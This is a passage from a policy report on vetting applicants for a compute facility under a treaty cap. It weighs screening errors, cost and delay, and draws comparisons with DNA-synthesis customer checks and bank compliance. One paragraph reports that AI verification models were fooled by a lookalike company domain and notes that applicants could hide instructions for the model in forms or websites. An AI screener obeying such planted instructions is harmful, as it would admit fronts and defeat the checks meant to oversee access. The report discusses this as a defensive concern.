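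Staff discovered this sale through the fee. If the university had kept paying and the team had kept working in the same building at the same pace, staff would probably have heard nothing until the six-monthly confirmation due on 1 September, and the research office might have signed that without asking its colleagues. The form should therefore ask directly whether anyone has sold, licensed or promised the model, and the office that sells inventions should sign it too.

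Staff also could not have undone the sale. If the start-up had been on the exclusion list, they could have withheld the remaining hours, but the start-up would have kept the half-trained model and could have looked for chips elsewhere. So the contract should require notice before the model changes hands and give staff perhaps 30 days to object.

The three researchers who stayed at the university may still want to finish their paper. They did nothing wrong and have already passed their identity checks, so staff could give them a new award of 2,000 hours in a day or two, provided the start-up lets them keep a copy of the model.

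## Weighing errors, cost and delay

When the checks are finished, staff have a file of confirmed facts, gaps and perhaps a few inconsistencies. They have to base a decision on it, and whatever method they use, they will admit some applicants who are fronts for someone else and refuse some honest ones.

### Four possible decisions

| What the file contains | Decision | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
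| All required checks complete and nothing unexplained | Admit | A student with a chip passport, whose supervisor confirms her project |
| A gap the applicant can't fill, or a doubt that account records could settle later | Admit with conditions | A company whose minority investor won't disclose its own shareholders gets 6,900 GPU-hours |
| A gap or contradiction the applicant could clear up | Ask for more | A company hasn't yet shown its contract with its only customer |
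| A confirmed match with the exclusion list, a proven lie, a hidden principal, a forbidden use, or a refusal to answer | Refuse | A shell company whose money comes from a barred laboratory |

If staff keep asking for more information until an applicant gives up, they have in effect refused the applicant without having to justify it. Each request should therefore state which fact staff need, and staff should accept any evidence that establishes it. After two rounds of questions, staff should choose one of the other three decisions.

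### Rules, points and panels

A fixed rule is quick and predictable, and rival member states can see that it applies equally to them. It handles missing evidence badly, because an applicant without the required document fails. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) describes an example from companies that make DNA to order. IBBIS, a non-profit that supports screening by these companies, drafted a form that required every well-established institution to have a biosafety officer approve orders for risky sequences. It then learned that some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. The form now lets such customers provide at least two other kinds of evidence instead, such as legal registration and biosafety training.

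Points scores make it hard to distinguish missing evidence from bad evidence, although they seem more flexible. Suppose the facility gives up to 30 points for identity, 30 for ownership, 25 for the project and 15 for funding, and the pass mark is 75. A seed-breeding company gets full marks on everything except ownership, because its country keeps the company register on paper and staff are still waiting for a copy. If staff count the gap as zero, the company scores 70 and fails, as would an otherwise identical company proven to have a hidden owner. If they leave ownership out of the sum, it gets a perfect 70 out of 70 even though staff don't know who owns it.

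A panel can ask why a document is missing and what other evidence would show the same thing. But panels are slow, two panels may decide the same case differently, and at an international facility the panellists may come from rival states. They may also lack the relevant knowledge. At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to judge the risk of several flagged sequences and came away with "new appreciation for the other side".

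The facility could use each method for a different part of the vetting. Fixed rules suit facts that settle a case on their own, such as a confirmed match with the exclusion list. A score can determine which files get further review, where a mistake delays the applicant but does not deny them access. Two reviewers would then decide most of those cases, and a panel would decide proposed refusals and the largest requests.

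### Twenty fronts among 2,000 applicants

The numbers in this example are invented. The facility receives 2,000 applications in a year, 20 from fronts and 1,980 from honest applicants. A first screen catches 80% of the fronts and wrongly flags 5% of the honest applicants. Reviewers then spend 40 hours on each flagged case. They confirm 75% of the flagged fronts and clear 90% of the flagged honest applicants.

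| | Fronts | Honest applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 20 | 1,980 |
| Flagged by the first screen | 16 | 99 |
| Refused after the second review | 12 | about 10 |
| Admitted after the second review | 4 | about 89 |
| Never flagged, and admitted | 4 | 1,881 |

The first screen wrongly flags only one honest applicant in twenty, but 99 of its 115 alarms are false because honest applicants far outnumber fronts. Refusing everyone it flagged would turn away about six honest applicants for every front. After the second review, the facility refuses 12 fronts and about 10 honest applicants, so nearly half the refusals are still wrong, and eight fronts get in. At 40 hours for each of the 115 flagged applicants, the second review takes 4,600 hours, or about 380 hours for each front it stops.

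Fronts are far more common among applicants whom the first screen flagged and reviewers then cleared (4 in 93) than among those the screen never flagged (4 in 1,885). Reviewers may therefore be right to clear an applicant and still release the compute time in stages.

The table below keeps the error rates the same and changes only the number of fronts.

| Fronts among 2,000 | Fronts refused | Fronts admitted | Honest applicants refused | Share of refusals that are wrong | Hours of review |
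|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1 | about 1 | 10 | 89% | 4,060 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 45% | 4,600 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 9 or 10 | 14% | 7,000 |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 9 | 7% | 10,000 |

The number of honest applicants refused hardly changes with the number of fronts, but a refusal is weaker evidence against an applicant when fronts are rare. If there are only two fronts, almost everyone the facility refuses is honest, and it spends nearly 3,400 hours for each front it stops.

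Nobody would know which row of the table applied to the facility. Staff could estimate the first screen's catch rate by submitting applications from invented fronts. *Global Shell Games* tested company providers this way. Checking a random 5% of the unflagged applicants would tell staff much less, because four times out of five the sample wouldn't contain any of the four missed fronts. It would also take about 3,800 more hours.

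The example also treats the two stages as independent. In practice, a front that prepared well enough to pass the first screen has probably prepared for the second too, so the real second review might do worse than 75%.

### What DNA suppliers catch

Gene-synthesis companies, which produce DNA to order for laboratories, have to make similar decisions about strangers. Some sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus, so many companies check orders against a database of "sequences of concern" and investigate the customer when they find a match.

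In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate that his team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had tested 38 of these companies with the FBI's approval. The buyer had no background in influenza research, gave a false name, and falsely claimed to work for an organisation that did no laboratory work. Thirty-six companies shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, enough to make it three times over. This was legal, and it may reflect how the companies screened sequences more than how they checked customers, since a company that doesn't recognise a fragment has no reason to investigate the buyer. More recently, IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* described ordering a short piece of the Ebola genome, which was delivered to a coworking office with no questions asked.

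In DNA synthesis screening, human review costs more than comparing sequences. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes a prototype that can screen ten billion letters of DNA a year for about $8,000. According to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, many commenters on American screening guidance said that manual review of false alarms was the greatest cost.

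Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, measured how much time and money AI could save. They built 41 customer profiles from real researchers and paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. Two experts and five AI models checked each customer's employer, type of institution, email domain and presence on sanctions lists, and looked for related work. Checking a customer took a person about 16 minutes and cost $14.04. With the best model and a person reviewing its report, it took two and a half minutes and cost $1.18.

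The experts were right on 89.0% of the individual checks and the best model on 90.2%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Each customer went through four checks, so if errors were independent, about a third of customers would have at least one wrong result.

The customers in the main test weren't trying to deceive anyone. In a small additional test, Acelas and colleagues invented a company, PathoSense Labs, whose web address differed from a real Belgian company's only in its ending. Eight of the ten AI set-ups found accurate information about the real company and used it to clear the fake one. An applicant could also hide instructions for the model in a form or on a website. Acelas and colleagues conclude that people should still make the final decision.

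AI would save the facility less than these figures suggest. Acelas and colleagues assume $54 an hour for a screener. At that rate, checking all 2,000 applicants in the invented example by hand would cost about $28,000, and AI would cut this to about $2,400. The second review would cost $248,000 at the same rate, but the actual cost would probably be higher because investigators earn more than customer-service staff. Halving the first screen's false alarms would save about $107,000, four times as much as automating that screen.

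### The new American rule for DNA orders

The United States now requires some of this screening under a policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026 and that takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more letters, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

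That last penalty gives institutions a reason to supervise their staff, but also to keep quiet about a colleague's mistake. The policy doesn't cover private buyers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays Esvelt's warning in *Science* that someone could order many DNA pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. In the same *Science* report, Drew Endy of Stanford University says that the standards agency NIST must do a great deal of work quickly without knowing whether it will get the money. The facility's founders could make the same mistake if they agree on strict checks and leave the budget for later.

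The European Commission proposed its own customer checks in December 2025. The American policy may reach further. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects foreign suppliers to adopt screening so they can keep selling to American buyers.

### What banks get for their money

Banks have decades more experience and spend far more. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software and so benefits from a large figure, put the worldwide cost of financial-crime compliance at $206 billion in 2023. Banks and their software suppliers commonly say that more than 90% of the alerts from automated monitoring are false alarms, compared with 86% in the invented example.

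It is much harder to say what the money achieves. Europol found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that European authorities investigated only about a tenth of the suspicious transaction reports they received. Ronald Pol estimated in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that authorities recover less than 0.1% of criminal money and that compliance costs more than a hundred times the amount recovered. His calculation depends on rough guesses about how much criminal money exists, and it can't include crimes that people didn't attempt because moving the money had become too difficult.

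There is better evidence that investigators use the reports. GAO surveyed six US federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that over 72% of their staff had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. So the records seem more useful than the alerts. The facility should expect something similar and keep good files even on applicants who raise no suspicion, because a later investigation may need them.

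Gene-synthesis companies and banks also divide the work with governments in a way that would suit the facility. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains that suppliers are expected to refuse suspicious orders and report them where appropriate, while governments find out whether a criminal is behind them. Facility staff likewise only need to decide whether to grant access. If they tried to prove a crime before refusing anyone, 40 hours a case wouldn't be nearly enough.

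### How long applicants wait

The 4,600 hours of review are about a year's work for three people who each spend 35 hours a week on cases. If applications arrive evenly through the year, reviewers get a little over two flagged cases a week and can just about keep up. If all 2,000 arrive for one annual deadline, the same three people need 44 weeks to finish. Britain decides nearly all its research-visa screenings within 30 working days. To match that, the facility would need 22 reviewers, who would have little to do for the rest of the year. Many start-ups would struggle to wait even the two months or so that an American export licence takes.

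The facility should therefore accept applications all year. It could also let flagged applicants start with 400 GPU-hours each while they wait, once they have passed the identity and exclusion-list checks. The 16 fronts would get 6,400 hours in total. On H100s this is about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, just below the treaty's approval level even if one principal controlled all 16. The 99 honest applicants could at least test their code. Early access wouldn't be safe for projects in fields such as virology, where a small model may be dangerous.

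### Who gets flagged by mistake

A false-alarm rate of 5% can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 1,600 of the honest applicants have good papers and the screen flags 3% of them, or 48 people. The other 380 come from countries with poor registers, or are new companies, and the screen flags 51 of them, or more than 13%. The overall rate is still 5%. Even if the second review treats both groups equally well, applicants in the smaller group are more than four times as likely to be wrongly refused.

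In a test by Acelas and colleagues, the AI models made the fewest errors on European customers, perhaps because the sources they searched cover Europe best. They were more often unable to determine whether sanctions applied to customers at Chinese institutions, because some institutions are on one country's list but not another's. The samples were small, with only 12 Chinese profiles. All 41 customers had publications, patents or some other public record, so the test provides little evidence about technicians, students and people at companies that work in secret.

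An email check can also wrongly exclude applicants. Carter and colleagues heard from DNA suppliers that in some parts of sub-Saharan Africa, genuine scientists at well-known universities commonly write from private email accounts. The facility should accept other evidence of affiliation, such as a call to the university's switchboard.

Common names cause a different kind of error. In 2011 a Californian car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because an alert on his credit report indicated that he might be on an American sanctions list. The credit agency, TransUnion, had compared only first and last names. When his lawsuit reached the US Supreme Court in 2021, it covered 8,185 people with similar alerts. Comparing birth dates removes many of these false matches, though Carter and colleagues note that names in non-Latin scripts remain difficult. Staff should also record each match they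 clear. Otherwise daily checks could flag the same person repeatedly.

Small companies suffer more from the same delay and paperwork. A university has a research office to answer questions, but at a six-person company the chief scientist may lose a week of work answering them. In a GAO review of banks, compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. New companies also often can't tell what would satisfy the checker. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* finds no agreement on whether registration is enough to verify a diagnostics start-up.

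Staff may also avoid whole groups if their employer blames them for every bad customer but never for a wrongful refusal. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies because of money-laundering risk. One of them, Dahabshiil, carried much of the money that Somalis abroad sent to their families. The facility can guard against such avoidance by publishing its rates of flags, refusals and delays by region and type of applicant, and by having someone outside the vetting office re-examine a sample of refusals.

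### Strict or light vetting

The facility can usually catch more fronts by flagging more applicants. The next table uses the same 2,000 applicants and second review, with three invented settings for the first screen.

| First screen | Fronts caught | Honest applicants flagged | Fronts admitted in the end | Honest applicants refused | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60% | 1% | 11 | 2 | about 1,270 |
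| Middle | 80% | 5% | 8 | 10 | 4,600 |
| Strict | 95% | 20% | about 6 | 40 | 16,600 |

Moving from the light screen to the middle one keeps out three more fronts and refuses about eight more honest applicants, or fewer than three for each additional front kept out. Moving from the middle screen to the strict one keeps out only about two more fronts, refuses 30 more honest applicants and takes another 12,000 hours. Leaving the hours aside, the strict screen is worth choosing over the middle one only if admitting one front does more harm than wrongly refusing 13 honest applicants.

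People who favour strict vetting would say that it easily does, because closing a front's account doesn't take back the model it trained. If the model helps someone make a weapon, the harm has no obvious upper limit. Even a harmless model could damage the treaty, because members might doubt the cap once they learned that a rival had secretly trained the model on machines they helped pay for. The table also leaves out the deterrent effect on some principals, who won't apply if they expect a thorough check.

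The case for light vetting is that a front with enough money can hire a real company and a real scientist, and will probably pass however strict the vetting is. Extra strictness then mostly burdens honest people who lack papers. Metering and inspection also provide protection after admission. Some honest people will give up before applying, and they don't appear in the table either.

Both arguments depend on how much damage a particular applicant could do, which varies far more than the settings in the table. A front with 3,000 GPU-hours can train only a small model, while one with 600,000 can get close to the treaty's ban. It makes sense to vet small requests lightly, except in dangerous fields, and to use the strict screen for requests large enough to justify the reviewers' time. If only 100 of the 1,980 honest applicants asked for that much, a strict screen would flag 20 of them instead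 of 396, and reviewers could spend much more than 40 hours on each.

Members should set targets for both kinds of error before the facility opens. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want 90% of DNA providers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests by 2030. They also want access to stay "low-cost and low-friction" for legitimate customers, but give no figure for that. At the facility, a target with a number would tend to take priority over one without, so members could require, for example, that staff wrongly refuse no more than one honest applicant in 200 and decide 95% of cases within 30 working days.

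### Refusals under a promise of access

A commercial supplier can be fairly relaxed about both errors. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened, so a customer refused by one company, honest or dishonest, can try another. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack complains that suppliers who skip the checks may win the order. He runs a DNA company and wants the law to bind his competitors, but the incentive he describes is real. Cloud companies are in much the same position while their competitors check less.

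Under a strict cap, a refused applicant may have no other source of compute, so both the benefit of refusing a front and the harm of refusing an honest applicant are greater than in a commercial market. A government that gave up its own chips in return for access will consider that promise broken if one of its hospitals is refused. If several governments conclude that the promise is worthless, they may start keeping their own chips, which would harm the cap more than many fronts could.

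Applicants should therefore get written reasons and an appeal to reviewers who had no part in the first decision. But appeals take time and can let in more fronts. Suppose all 22 refused applicants in the original example appeal, and the new reviewers are as accurate as the old ones and make independent mistakes. They would spend about 880 hours and admit nine of the ten honest applicants and three of the 12 fronts. The facility would then have admitted 11 fronts in all and refused one honest applicant. Admitting successful appellants in stages, at least for the first few months, would limit what those three fronts could do.
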